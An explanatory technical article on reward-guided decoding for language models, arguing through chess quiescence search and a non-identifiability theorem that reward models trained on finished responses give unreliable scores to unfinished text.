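# How scoring unfinished text can mislead reward-guided decoding

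## What is reward-guided decoding, and when does it score unfinished text?

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a large language model while it generates text. A second model, the reward model, scores candidate text, and the decoding program uses these scores to choose which words, passages or drafts to keep. The scores are meant to reflect how good people would find the text. The language model's weights stay fixed. Developers more often improve a model's behaviour by training it further on human judgements, but this takes a lot of computing and has to be redone when the judgements change. With reward-guided decoding, they can load a different reward model instead.

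The trouble is timing. Developers train most reward models on finished responses, yet many decoders apply them to responses that have barely begun.

### The two models

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoder picks one, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The prefix is the response so far, and a continuation is any text that could follow the prefix and finish the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Ordinary decoding is either greedy (take the most probable token) or random (draw a token in proportion to its probability). The base model is the model that proposes the text, before any steering is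 applied.

The reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Nobody can say directly that a reply deserves 3.7, so the training data are comparisons: two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the Bradley-Terry model of such comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge picks the first item over the second is the first strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, that chance depends only on the difference between the scores:

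P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, the model gives the human's choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes its score up and the other response's score down.

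The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt does not change it. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) conclude in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that raw scores are therefore not comparable across prompts. More importantly, every term of the loss uses the scores of two complete responses, never the score of a prefix.

The scores are rough even for complete responses. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained their reward model on a dataset with 112,000 pairs of replies, where crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless reply in each pair. On held-out pairs, the model's scores matched the workers' choices 74.58% of the time.

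### What steering aims at

Picking whatever scores highest would be a bad idea, since some very strange text can score well. The usual aim is a compromise, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, write as

target(y | x) ∝ base(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The new probability of a response is the base model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the scaled reward, r/β, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives this form by finding, among all possible distributions, the one that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has drifted from the base model's. Setting the derivative to zero gives a new log-probability equal to the old one plus r/β, minus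 a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

A small β means strong steering. Take two responses with base probabilities 0.02 and 0.01 and rewards 1 and 2. With β = 1 their weights become 0.054 and 0.074, and the second response overtakes the first. With β = 10 the first stays nearly twice as likely. (Some papers put β in front of the reward instead, so that a large β is the strong setting.)

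The formula can't be applied directly because its rescaling constant is a sum over every response the model could produce. Practical methods approximate the target distribution or aim for a similar one, and they differ most in when they use the reward model.

### From the last token to every token

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes all possible responses as a tree, with prefixes as the branching points and finished responses as the leaves. Some methods compare only finished responses, while others score prefixes and use those scores to allocate computation. Hariri and colleagues note that many practical systems do both.

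Best-of-N is a simple method that scores only complete responses, the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The base model generates N responses independently, the reward model scores each one, and the decoder returns the one with the highest score.

Speculative Rejection, from *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024), starts the same way but with far more drafts than the hardware could finish. When the graphics processor is about to run out of memory, the program scores all the unfinished drafts, drops a set fraction with the lowest scores, and lets the rest grow until memory fills again. The method therefore scores prefixes at a handful of points per response.

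Segment methods score more often. In Cascade Reward Sampling, the base model generates a short stretch of text, the reward model scores the response so far, including that stretch, and the decoder either accepts the stretch or samples another. Li and colleagues end a stretch where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the response into blocks of fixed length, samples several candidates for each block, and keeps the one that gives the highest-scoring prefix.

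ARGS, short for "alignment as reward-guided search", goes all the way down to the token. At every step it takes the k most probable next tokens, attaches each in turn to the prefix, and asks the reward model for a score. Each candidate's total is

total = log-probability of the token + w · reward of the prefix including the token

and the greedy version appends the token with the highest total. Suppose two candidates remain in play. Token A has a log-probability of −0.5 (a probability of about 61%) and a prefix reward of 0.2. Token B has a log-probability of −1.2 (about 30%) and a prefix reward of 1.0. Khanov and colleagues used w = 1.5 in their main experiments, which gives

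A: −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.2 = −0.2

B: −1.2 + 1.5 × 1.0 = 0.3

So the decoder appends B, although the base model gave A twice the probability. With any weight below 0.875, the decoder would have appended A. Either way, the choice is final, and the next step starts from the longer prefix.

Another version of ARGS draws the token at random, with probabilities based on these totals. At a temperature of 1, the neutral setting, it would pick B 62% of the time and A 38%. This applies the target formula to one token, with w in place of 1/β, except that ARGS uses the reward of a prefix where the formula uses the reward of a finished response. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling for Quality* that a correct weight for a prefix must also include an average over its possible continuations, and that a weight built from the prefix alone does not in general lead to the same distribution.

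On test prompts from the same dataset, Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS earned an average reward 19.56% higher than greedy decoding, as measured by the reward model that steered it. GPT-4, as an outside judge, rated the ARGS response better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. Raising the weight w helped only up to a point, after which even the average reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a heavy weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the response as a whole.

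### Why anyone scores early

One reason to score unfinished text is to save computation. Best-of-N generates N full responses and throws away all but one, and most of the discarded text may come from drafts that were poor from the first sentence. Sun and colleagues give an example with a prompt that asks how to hack into a bank account. A draft that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 when complete. A draft that opened by describing how hackers begin scored −1.88 and then −0.50, so finishing it wasted computation. In a batch of 1,000 drafts, stopping every draft that scored below the eventual winner after 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens. The winner isn't known at that point, so the actual algorithm, Speculative Rejection, has to estimate the cut-off. Even so, best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 processors to match the reward that Speculative Rejection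 reached on one.

Scoring too often is expensive in its own way. Li and colleagues counted how many times each method runs either model to produce one response, using LLaMA-7B, a small open model that was already old by 2024:

| When the reward model scores | Example | What the score decides | Base model runs | Reward model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | ARGS, by Khanov and colleagues | Which token comes next | 128 | 5,120 |
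| Every segment | Cascade Reward Sampling, by Li and colleagues | Whether to keep a new segment | 833 | 39 |
| A few pruning points | Speculative Rejection, by Sun and colleagues | Which drafts to stop | not counted | not counted |
| Only at the end | Best-of-N | Which finished draft to return | 2,560 | 20 |

The totals are 5,248 runs for ARGS, 2,580 for best-of-N and 873 for the segment method. Generating 100 responses took 239 minutes with ARGS, 235 with best-of-N and 76 with the segment method.

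These figures are dated and depend on the settings. The best-of-N row assumes 20 drafts of 128 tokens. The ARGS row assumes 40 candidates per token, but Khanov and colleagues used 10 for their main results. By the same arithmetic, that would take 1,408 runs, fewer than best-of-N. The reward model can also be much smaller than the base model. In one of their setups, steering with 10 candidates took only 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding. The N drafts in best-of-N are independent, so a server with spare capacity can generate them in parallel. Early scoring then mostly saves hardware use, and the user may not wait any less.

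The other reason to score unfinished text is that the decoder can reject a bad opening and use its remaining compute to continue a better one. Best-of-N can only choose among drafts that the base model produced unaided. If one response in a thousand is acceptable, 20 drafts will include an acceptable one only about 2% of the time.

Quamar and colleagues tested a version of this idea by spending most of the sampling on the first blocks, for instance 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates instead of 3 for each of four blocks. With Llama-3.1-8B on helpful-and-harmless prompts, responses steered this way beat unsteered ones 78% of the time, against 69% for best-of-30 at the same budget. The gain appeared in nearly every combination of model and task they tried, though Pythia-6.9B did slightly worse than best-of-N on school mathematics. They call their scorers process reward models, a name for models trained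 to judge intermediate steps, but they describe the one they used on the helpful-and-harmless prompts as a general-purpose reward model fine-tuned on human preference data.

A decoder that changes course early may also discard the start of the best response. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses decoders that prune prefixes by the base model's own probabilities, and constructs a case in which pruning has a fixed chance of discarding the best response, however many samples the decoder draws. Best-of-N avoids this mistake because it chooses only among complete responses. The proof concerns probabilities rather than rewards, but a reward score that ranks prefixes wrongly can similarly cause the decoder to discard a good draft before it is finished.

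### Who uses it

Scoring finished drafts is the more established practice. Jacobson and colleagues call best-of-N widely used and cite deployed applications that use it. In a research experiment described in Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using the computing equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. Anthropic did not offer this method in the product at the time.

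The clearest commercial use of scores on unfinished output is at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Yang and colleagues added reward-guided decoding to its live-stream recommender, which raised the click rate by 0.392% in a two-week test with real users. This is weak evidence about how well an ordinary reward model scores unfinished prose, because the recommender generates short codes that stand for items, and its scorer learned from every partial code as well as from full ones. Work by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues at LinkedIn is closer to this report's subject, though it is still research. They use scores on unfinished text to steer general language models block by block, and report large gains in programming and mathematics.

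In *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, score only complete responses. They cut a complete response at a random point, have the base model rewrite everything after the cut, and score the new response before accepting or rejecting it. This method can change course without scoring unfinished text, but it has to generate a full ending each time.

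Most of the methods above score prefixes, and their inventors knew this was questionable. Sun and colleagues point out that reward models normally learn from full responses, and that a draft may continue in an unexpected way. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) go further and doubt that ARGS's prefix scores are reasonable at all. In the worked example, token B won because its prefix scored 1.0 and A's scored 0.2. Those scores might measure the quality of the fragment as if the response stopped there, or they might predict the quality of the finished response, which is what a value function does and what the decoder needs. The training loss doesn't require the scores to do either, so it is unclear what a score on an unfinished response means.

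## What did chess programs teach about judging unfinished positions?

A chess game has a definite result only at the end, but a program must choose its moves long before then, so it needs a way to score unfinished positions. Chess programmers had to decide what such a score meant as early as 1950, before any computer had played a complete game. The first people to write about this saw that a simple score was fairly reliable in some positions and meaningless in others, so they designed programs that kept playing out moves until they reached a position where the score made sense.

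### Fixed-depth search

A chess program cannot play out every line to the end of the game. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. One move by each side then gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. At a million lines a second, a computer would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

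So the program stops early and puts a number on whatever position it has reached. This number is the static evaluation, a score for a position given without looking at further moves. Shannon's illustrative formula was

score = 200·K + 9·Q + 5·R + 3·(B + N) + P − 0.5·W + 0.1·M

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's: kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns, weak pawns (W) and legal moves (M). A positive score favours White. The king's weight of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else. Shannon described the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates.

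To choose a move, the program tries each of its own moves, then each reply, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the positions there and works backward, taking the highest score wherever White moves and the lowest wherever Black moves. Programmers call this minimax, and they measure its depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. For a depth of two plies,

value = max over White's moves of ( min over Black's replies of score )

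In Shannon's small example, White has three moves. After Black's best replies, the moves score +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first one.

Now suppose that White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends, and this capture is the last ply of the search. The program counts the pieces and returns +1. On the next move Black's pawn takes the queen, and the true result is 1 − 9 = −8. The score is wrong because the program counted the pieces halfway through an exchange, not because the piece values are wrong.

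Shannon saw this and restricted the formula to "relatively quiescent positions", whose evaluation is unlikely to change sharply in the next few moves. Later programmers called these positions quiet. Shannon thought it better to play out exchanges in progress than to add terms for them to the formula. His improved design included a separate stability test. Roughly, a position failed if a less valuable piece attacked a more valuable one, a piece had more attackers than defenders, or certain checks were possible. The program would keep searching until a position passed, going at least two moves deep and never more than about ten.

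Alan Turing had the same idea. In 1948 he and David Champernowne wrote rules for a chess program that no machine of the time ran. Champernowne recalled, in a passage quoted in ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, that they followed captures at least until no further capture was immediately possible. Turing's essay *Chess* (1953), which Copeland reprints from the typescript, gives a full set of rules. The player examines every white move and every black reply. After that, the player examines only "considerable" moves: recaptures, captures of undefended pieces, captures of a more valuable piece by a less valuable one, and checkmates. When no such move remains, the position is "dead", and its value is White's material divided by Black's. While such moves remain, the player to move can choose the best one or accept the value as it stands.

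### Quiescence search

Later programs turned this into a short routine called quiescence search, which searches on from unstable positions until they are quiet and only then evaluates them. The main search runs the routine at its last ply, where a simpler program would just take the static score. Without the refinements that make it fast, it looks like this:

```
settle(position):
    best = static score of position, for the player to move
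    for each capture the player can make:
        score = -settle(position after the capture)
        if score > best:
            best = score
    return best
```

The routine scores the position as it stands, tries each capture, and runs itself again on the result. It needs the minus sign because the players take turns, and what is good for one is bad for the other. Every capture removes a piece from the board, so the captures must eventually run out.

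In the earlier example, White's queen takes a defended pawn. It is then Black's turn, and Black is a pawn down, so `best` starts at −1. Black has one capture, pawn takes queen. This leaves White at −8 with nothing to take, so the inner run returns −8, and the minus sign makes that +8 for Black. The routine replaces −1 with +8. White's capture is therefore worth −8, and the main search will choose almost any other move over it. If the pawn had been undefended, Black would have had no capture, and White's score would have stayed at +1.

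The routine's first line is there because players don't have to capture. Chessprogramming wiki's *Quiescence* calls the initial value the stand-pat score, after the poker term for playing a hand without drawing cards. It rests on the assumption that a player who declines every capture can usually find a quiet move that keeps the score at least as high. This fails in zugzwang, where every move makes the player's position worse. It is also unsafe when the player is in check, since there may be no good way out. Many programs therefore drop the stand-pat option in check and search every escape.

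Practical versions also keep two bounds, alpha and beta, which record the score each side can already secure elsewhere in the search. The routine stops searching a line once that line can no longer affect the choice of move. Programs also skip captures that clearly lose material.

Even so, quiescence search accounts for 50% to 90% of all the positions a program visits, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, although each individual search is short. *Chess Programming Part V* reports an average of four to six captures per position and says the search takes at least half the processing time. Adding checks to the list of moves takes even more time, because a series of checks can go on for a long time without achieving anything. Programs that include checks usually allow them only in the first few plies.

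### The horizon effect

The routine follows captures, but a player can be in serious trouble even when no capture is available. Because the search stops at a fixed depth, a program can delay a bad event past that depth and score the position as if the event would never happen. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this problem the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) traced it to an interaction between the static evaluation and the rules for ending the search.

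The standard example is a trapped bishop, which Berliner analysed in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). Black's pawns attack a white bishop that has one square to retreat to, and a further pawn push will trap it there. The program searches three plies. If White retreats at once, Black pushes the pawn, White makes any move, and the quiescence search finds that Black can take the bishop. But White can first advance a central pawn to attack a knight. Black's best reply is to take that pawn, and the bishop then retreats on the third ply. No capture wins the bishop yet, so the quiescence search scores the bishop as safe, even though Black can trap it on the next move by pushing the pawn.

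With a bishop worth 3, and assuming White gets nothing in return, the count is:

| White's first move | Score when the search ends | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat the bishop | −3 | −3 |
| Give up a pawn first | −1 | −4 |

The program picks −1 over −3 and ends up with −4. Then it faces the same choice again. In Berliner's position, the next delaying move would probably be to give up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a winning position into a hopeless one. *Which nodes to search?*, a set of 1997 UC Irvine lecture notes by David Eppstein, describes a program that similarly gives up one pawn after another trying to save a knight it will lose anyway.

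Quiescence search is part of the cause here. The main search considers every move, including the quiet pawn push that traps the bishop, but the quiescence search considers only captures. When White gives up a pawn, the pawn push moves out of the main search and into the quiescence search, which can't find it.

Berliner called this the negative horizon effect, and Turing's essay already contains what looks like a case of it. Turing worked through the rules by hand in a game against a weak player. Near the end, facing checkmate, the rules had White give up a bishop for a pawn with check and then a rook for a pawn with check, but Black gave mate on the next move anyway. Turing's comment on the rook move, in Copeland's edition, is "Heads in the sand!" The rules covered every possibility only for one white move and one black reply, and each check used up both, so the mate was left out of the calculation.

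Searching a few plies deeper doesn't necessarily help. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) shows a position based on a study by the computer scientist Hermann Kaindl. A white bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal, and the queen can't step aside because Black's king is behind it. Black can block the diagonal with a pawn. The bishop takes it, and Black can repeat this with three more pawns. Those four pawn moves and four captures fill an eight-ply search, which may then score the line as if Black had lost four pawns but saved the queen.

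In the positive horizon effect, the program takes a gain early that it could have had later in a better form. In one of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. If White pushes it at once, Black has to give up a knight to stop it, and the whole exchange fits into a three-ply search. By Shannon's values, White gains a knight for a pawn, or +2. But White could first make two bishop moves that Black can't prevent, after which the pawn becomes a queen and Black can't trade the knight for it, a gain of 9 − 1 = +8. The program takes the +2 because the +8 lies beyond its horizon. It also makes the win harder, because it must then force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight.

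In another case, White can open a file, a column of the board, for a rook at any time. An open file earns points in the static evaluation, so the program opens it immediately. Black then brings a rook to the same file and the advantage mostly disappears. Human players have the rule "do not open a file until you are ready to use it". White should move the rook there first and open the file later.

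Berliner thought the two forms needed different remedies. The negative form would disappear if the program considered the same kinds of moves in the quiescence search as in the main search. Another option was to record every threat found in the main search and check for those threats again at the end. The positive form is harder to attribute to the search. In the promotion example, a program would need to know that a gain it has found may be available later in a better form, and then look for that form. Berliner compared such a pawn to money in the bank, which one shouldn't spend before considering the different ways to use it.

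Some programs already used a simpler defence. When a new line scored best so far, they searched it two plies further to see whether its advantage held up. This works in the bishop example because the pawn push appears within the extra two plies, but it fails against a threat that takes two or more moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon further away would not solve the problem.

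Programmers later disagreed about how much the effect matters in practice. In remarks collected in Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect*, Amir Ban argued in 1998 that exposure to the effect usually limits a program's strength more than its search depth does, and that searching deeper everywhere is a poor way to reduce it. Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote the 1983 world champion program Cray Blitz, wrote in 2006 that searching deeper along selected lines can reduce the effect but nothing can eliminate it. But *Minimaxing* (Kaindl, 1988) cites a 1981 study in which Berliner himself found that the effect seldom changes the move a program plays once the search is deep enough. These views are compatible, because delaying moves tend to come one after another, so even a rare error can decide a game.

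Quiescence search misses more than trapped pieces. Marsland lists forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and threats of checkmate, both of which often begin with a quiet move. Quiescence search also misses long plans. In an endgame that Berliner describes, White wins easily by marching the king around to attack Black's pawns from the side. Programs of the time searched five plies, found nothing to win, and moved the king to the centre because central squares scored well. On the next move, the king was already on its best square, so any king move lowered the score, and the program moved the king back off that square. The position had no forcing moves for a quiescence search to follow.

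### Extending the search in selected places

Programmers also let the main search run deeper along some lines. These search extensions have an advantage over quiescence search because they consider every move, including quiet ones. It is natural to extend the search when a player is in check, because the player has few legal replies, so the extra depth takes little computation, and a static score means little until the threat is resolved.

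An extension that triggers too often can make the search enormous or even endless. The notes from UC Irvine describe a safeguard in which the program counts depth in units of 1/24 of a ply. An ordinary move uses 24 units, while an interesting one might use only 12, so the search goes one ply deeper for every two interesting moves. As long as every move uses at least one unit, the search must end.

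Choosing the right moves to extend is difficult. Kaindl reports that Ken Thompson changed Belle, the world champion program of 1980, to count each capture as half a ply. The change seemed reasonable because following captures works so well in quiescence search, but Belle did badly in several games and Thompson undid it. Captures are also the quickest way to show that a bad move is bad, so Belle spent its time searching deeper in lines that it was about to reject.

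Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) found a way to decide which moves to search deeper using only the program's scores, without chess knowledge such as rules about checks or captures. If one move in a position scores much better than all the alternatives, the program searches that move deeper, which they called a singular extension. A player with only one good move is effectively forced to play it, so the result depends heavily on whether that move works. ChipTest, the program that used the method, won the North American computer championship in 1987. Many people credited its speed, but Anantharaman and colleagues argue that the extensions were the major factor. They built the program, so they were not neutral judges, but the method was also used in Deep Blue or its predecessors.

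### Quiet according to which evaluator?

A capture search settles the piece count, but most static evaluations contain other terms that can also change sharply. In another of Berliner's positions, White wants a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. A program searching five plies first trades a pawn and a rook, so that the knight arrives on the last ply. No important captures remain and Black's pawn move falls outside the search, so the evaluation awards points for the central knight even though the trades have gained White nothing. Berliner therefore argued that a program must settle every quantity its evaluation counts.

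Kaindl gave a precise definition of a quiet position, which depends on the evaluator as well as the game. A position is n-ply-quiescent for a given evaluator if its static score equals the score from a full search n plies deeper that uses the same evaluator at the end. The position after the queen takes the defended pawn has a static score of +1 and a one-ply score of −8, so it is not 1-ply-quiescent. An evaluator that accounted for the threatened recapture and returned −8 immediately would make the same position 1-ply-quiescent. Exact equality is rare in practice, so Kaindl suggests accepting a small difference.

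Because this definition doesn't mention captures or chess, the same test can be applied to any score for unfinished work, including a reward model's score for a prefix. The test is whether the score holds after a few more steps. Passing it doesn't make a score reliable. An evaluator that gave every position a score of 5 would make every position quiet, but it would be useless. A score can also be stable but wrong, or stay the same for n plies and drop sharply on the next one.

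Kaindl assumed that evaluators make fewer errors in quiet positions than in others, and that quiet positions are a small minority. If both are true, they would help explain why deeper search improves play so much in real games, even though theorists have constructed games in which it makes play worse. Kaindl could not prove this. The evidence for the first assumption was mainly practical, since programmers would hardly devote so much computing time to quiescence search if it didn't help.

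Don Beal worked on a version of quiescence search that would apply beyond chess. In 1980, according to Kaindl, Beal called a position consistent if its static score matched the result of searching one ply further, which is Kaindl's definition with n = 1. The chapter "A generalised quiescence search algorithm" in Beal's thesis, which shares its title with a 1990 paper, starts from the null move, an imaginary turn in which the player passes. Passing is almost always worse than the best real move, the exception being zugzwang, so the score after a pass normally gives a minimum for what the position is worth. The stand-pat score relies on the same assumption.

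By 1991, chess programmers still had no agreed method for deciding which unsettled positions to search further. Marsland called this an open question and noted that some commercial programs managed well without any quiescence search, by calculating the outcome of exchanges directly.

### Training the evaluator

Shannon and Turing both set their piece values by hand, and both suggested that a program might improve them from experience. Shannon proposed a higher-level program that would vary the coefficients and keep the ones that won the most games, and Turing suggested much the same. Shannon also thought the evaluation should cover advantages that last longer than the lines the program can search, such as a sound pawn structure, while the search should handle forks and exchanges.

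That division affects which positions belong in the training data. Suppose a programmer adjusts the coefficients to predict the results of finished games, and the data include many positions where a queen has just taken a defended pawn. The side that took the pawn is one pawn ahead but usually loses. The adjustment will therefore lower the value of a pawn, even though that value was already reasonable. Leaving such positions out avoids the problem. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, evaluates positions with a small neural network. By default, the software that trains this network skips positions where the player to move is in check or where the best move on record is a capture. The engine then relies on its search to reach positions like those the network learned from.

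DeepMind took a different approach with AlphaZero, which it introduced in 2017. AlphaZero's network learned from games that the program played against itself. It gave each position a value v, and training reduced the average of

(z − v)²

where z is the final result of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If positions of a certain kind lead to a win seven times in ten and a loss three times in ten, the best v is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is the expected result. The training positions included ones in the middle of an exchange, so a queen that the opponent was about to take could already lower v. AlphaZero still searched ahead, but it had no quiescence search and applied the network to whatever positions it reached.

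AlphaZero's v is a value function. It estimates the expected final result of a game from the current position, assuming AlphaZero's own play from there. A value function for text likewise estimates the expected final score of an unfinished response, given a stated way of continuing it. An ordinary reward model is trained on finished responses, so using it to score unfinished text is like fitting a chess evaluator only to the last position of each game and then using it on move 15.

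## Why can a reward model be right about finished responses and arbitrary about unfinished ones?

The training loss never uses the score of a prefix, so two reward models can agree on every finished response and have the same loss, yet give opposite scores to the same opening sentence. In a 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues stated the theorem that a reward model minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on finished responses may give any prefix any score.

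### The theorem

A response counts as finished here only if it includes the end token, so no prefix is also a finished response. The proof then takes four steps.

1. Take a reward model r that makes the loss as small as possible.
2. Define a second model, r′, that gives every finished response the same score as r and gives every prefix an arbitrary number.
3. Each term of the loss depends only on the scores of two finished responses. Replacing r with r′ changes neither score, so the loss stays the same.
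4. So r′ also minimises the loss, whatever its prefix scores are.

More data wouldn't help, because further comparisons of finished responses only add terms of the same kind.

Rashid and colleagues prove it slightly differently. They treat the score of a prefix as a running total of rewards for its tokens. Training can fix the total for the finished response, but many sets of token rewards add up to that total. For a three-token response with a final score of 6, all of these fit:

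| Token rewards | Score after one token | Score after two tokens | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 100, −103, 9 | 100 | −3 | 6 |

The row with 0, 0, 6 is the extreme case that Rashid and colleagues describe, where the score stays at zero until the last token. If ARGS used such a model, every unfinished prefix would score zero, so ARGS would rank the tokens that continue the response exactly as the base model does. The reward could only affect when the response stops, because a candidate that ends the response gets its full score. A developer could test this reward model on finished pairs, find it excellent, and still get almost no steering from it. The loss also allows a model that gives the lowest scores to the most promising prefixes, and a decoder using that model would steer towards bad openings.

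Best-of-N would work equally well with any of these models, because it uses only the final scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this kind of ambiguity in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Several reward functions often fit the same data, even when the data is unlimited. This is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended application. That is true for best-of-N but not for token-by-token decoding, which also uses the scores of unfinished responses.

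Potential shaping, an older idea that Skalse and colleagues build on, also shows the difference. It adds Φ(new prefix) − Φ(old prefix) to each token's reward. Here Φ can be any function of the prefix that is zero for the empty response and for finished ones. The additions cancel over a whole response, so a planner that maximises the total reward makes the same choices as before. But the score of each unfinished prefix changes by Φ(prefix), which can be any number, and a greedy decoder compares those scores.

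### Why the scores may still be informative

The proof treats a reward model as a lookup table with a separate entry for each text. A real reward model is a neural network that uses the same weights for every text, so training it on finished responses also changes its scores for prefixes. If it has learned to give insulting replies low scores, it will probably give a low score to a prefix that already contains an insult. The theorem shows that the loss guarantees nothing about prefix scores, but it doesn't show how good those scores are in practice.

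The evidence is mixed on whether scores for unfinished responses are informative. Quamar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between the score after the first block of text and the final score, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes ordinary reward models' mid-response scores as noise.

The problem comes partly from how a decoder gets the score. Nikulkov explains that standard training uses the network's output at the last token of a response, usually the end token, and discards its output at every earlier token. A decoder that reads the output in the middle of a response is using a number that played no part in training. It could instead append an end token to the prefix and score the result as a finished response. Training does shape that score, but the score measures how good the response would be if it stopped there, and most good answers would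 be poor if they stopped after ten words.

Cutting a response at an arbitrary point also affects its score for reasons unrelated to its content. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), a paper on steering models that describe images, notes that a reward model's score partly depends on whether the text is well formed. A better response can score lower than a worse one just because it was cut off mid-word.

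### What a prefix score could mean

Even if the scores carry information, it could be the wrong information, because a prefix score could reasonably measure several things. In the formulas below, p is a prefix, c is a continuation, base(c | p) is the probability that the base model writes c after p, and r(p + c) is the final reward. The formulas leave out the prompt.

One possibility is the quality of the text so far. In an ordinary conversation this might be the score of the response if it ended now:

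quality(p) = r(p + end token)

In mathematics, the score of an unfinished solution usually measures whether the steps so far are correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses this definition but notes that other researchers use the name "process reward model" for models that predict eventual success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, defines the score as the probability that the final answer is correct, given the prefix. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns against mixing up the two. They can easily disagree, since a solution may consist entirely of correct algebra that leads nowhere, or contain a slip that the model corrects two lines later.

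A prediction of the final reward is a value function. If the base model writes the rest of the response, the value of a prefix is

V(p) = Σ_c base(c | p) · r(p + c)

The value of a prefix is the average final reward, with each continuation weighted by its probability. The same prefix has a different value if something else writes the rest, such as a stronger model or the base model with steering, so Nikulkov warns that the expected reward is "not intrinsic prefix quality". Reinforcement learning research often uses the action value, which is the expected result of choosing a particular action and then continuing in a specified way. For text, the action is a token. Adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, so the token's action value is the value of that longer prefix.

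Instead of the average, a score could give the best or worst reward that is still reachable:

best(p) = max over c of r(p + c)

worst(p) = min over c of r(p + c)

Scoring a prefix by the best or worst reward it could lead to is not much use if every possible continuation counts. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so almost any prefix could lead to an apology and a perfect answer, or to a stream of abuse. The best possible reward would then be nearly the same for every prefix, and so would the worst. A practical version has to ignore very unlikely continuations. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, pursue a goal close to the worst case. Their decoder tracks whether the response still meets a safety constraint, and is designed to produce safe responses with a probability approaching one.

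### The score that the target distribution requires

None of these is quite what the usual target of steering calls for. That target gives each response a weight of base(y) · exp( r(y)/β ), where a small β means strong steering. To find the right probability for the next token, start by adding up the weights of all responses that begin with p. The base probability of each one is base(p) · base(c | p), so the total is

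weight(p) = base(p) · Σ_c base(c | p) · exp( r(p + c)/β )

The sum is an average over continuations, but an average of exponentials. Taking its logarithm and multiplying by β turns it back into a number on the reward scale, called the soft value:

soft(p) = β · log Σ_c base(c | p) · exp( r(p + c)/β )

So weight(p) = base(p) · exp( soft(p)/β ). The target probability of token t after p is the weight of the longer prefix divided by the weight of p:

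target(t | p) = base(t | p) · exp( (soft(p + t) − soft(p))/β )

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, derive the same rule and prove that drawing tokens from it one at a time gives exactly the target distribution over whole responses. The term soft(p) is the same for every candidate token, so a decoder only needs

log base(t | p) + soft(p + t)/β

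This is the ARGS total with the soft value in place of the prefix reward. If a reward model's prefix scores happened to equal the soft values, and the random version of ARGS considered every token, it would sample from the right distribution.

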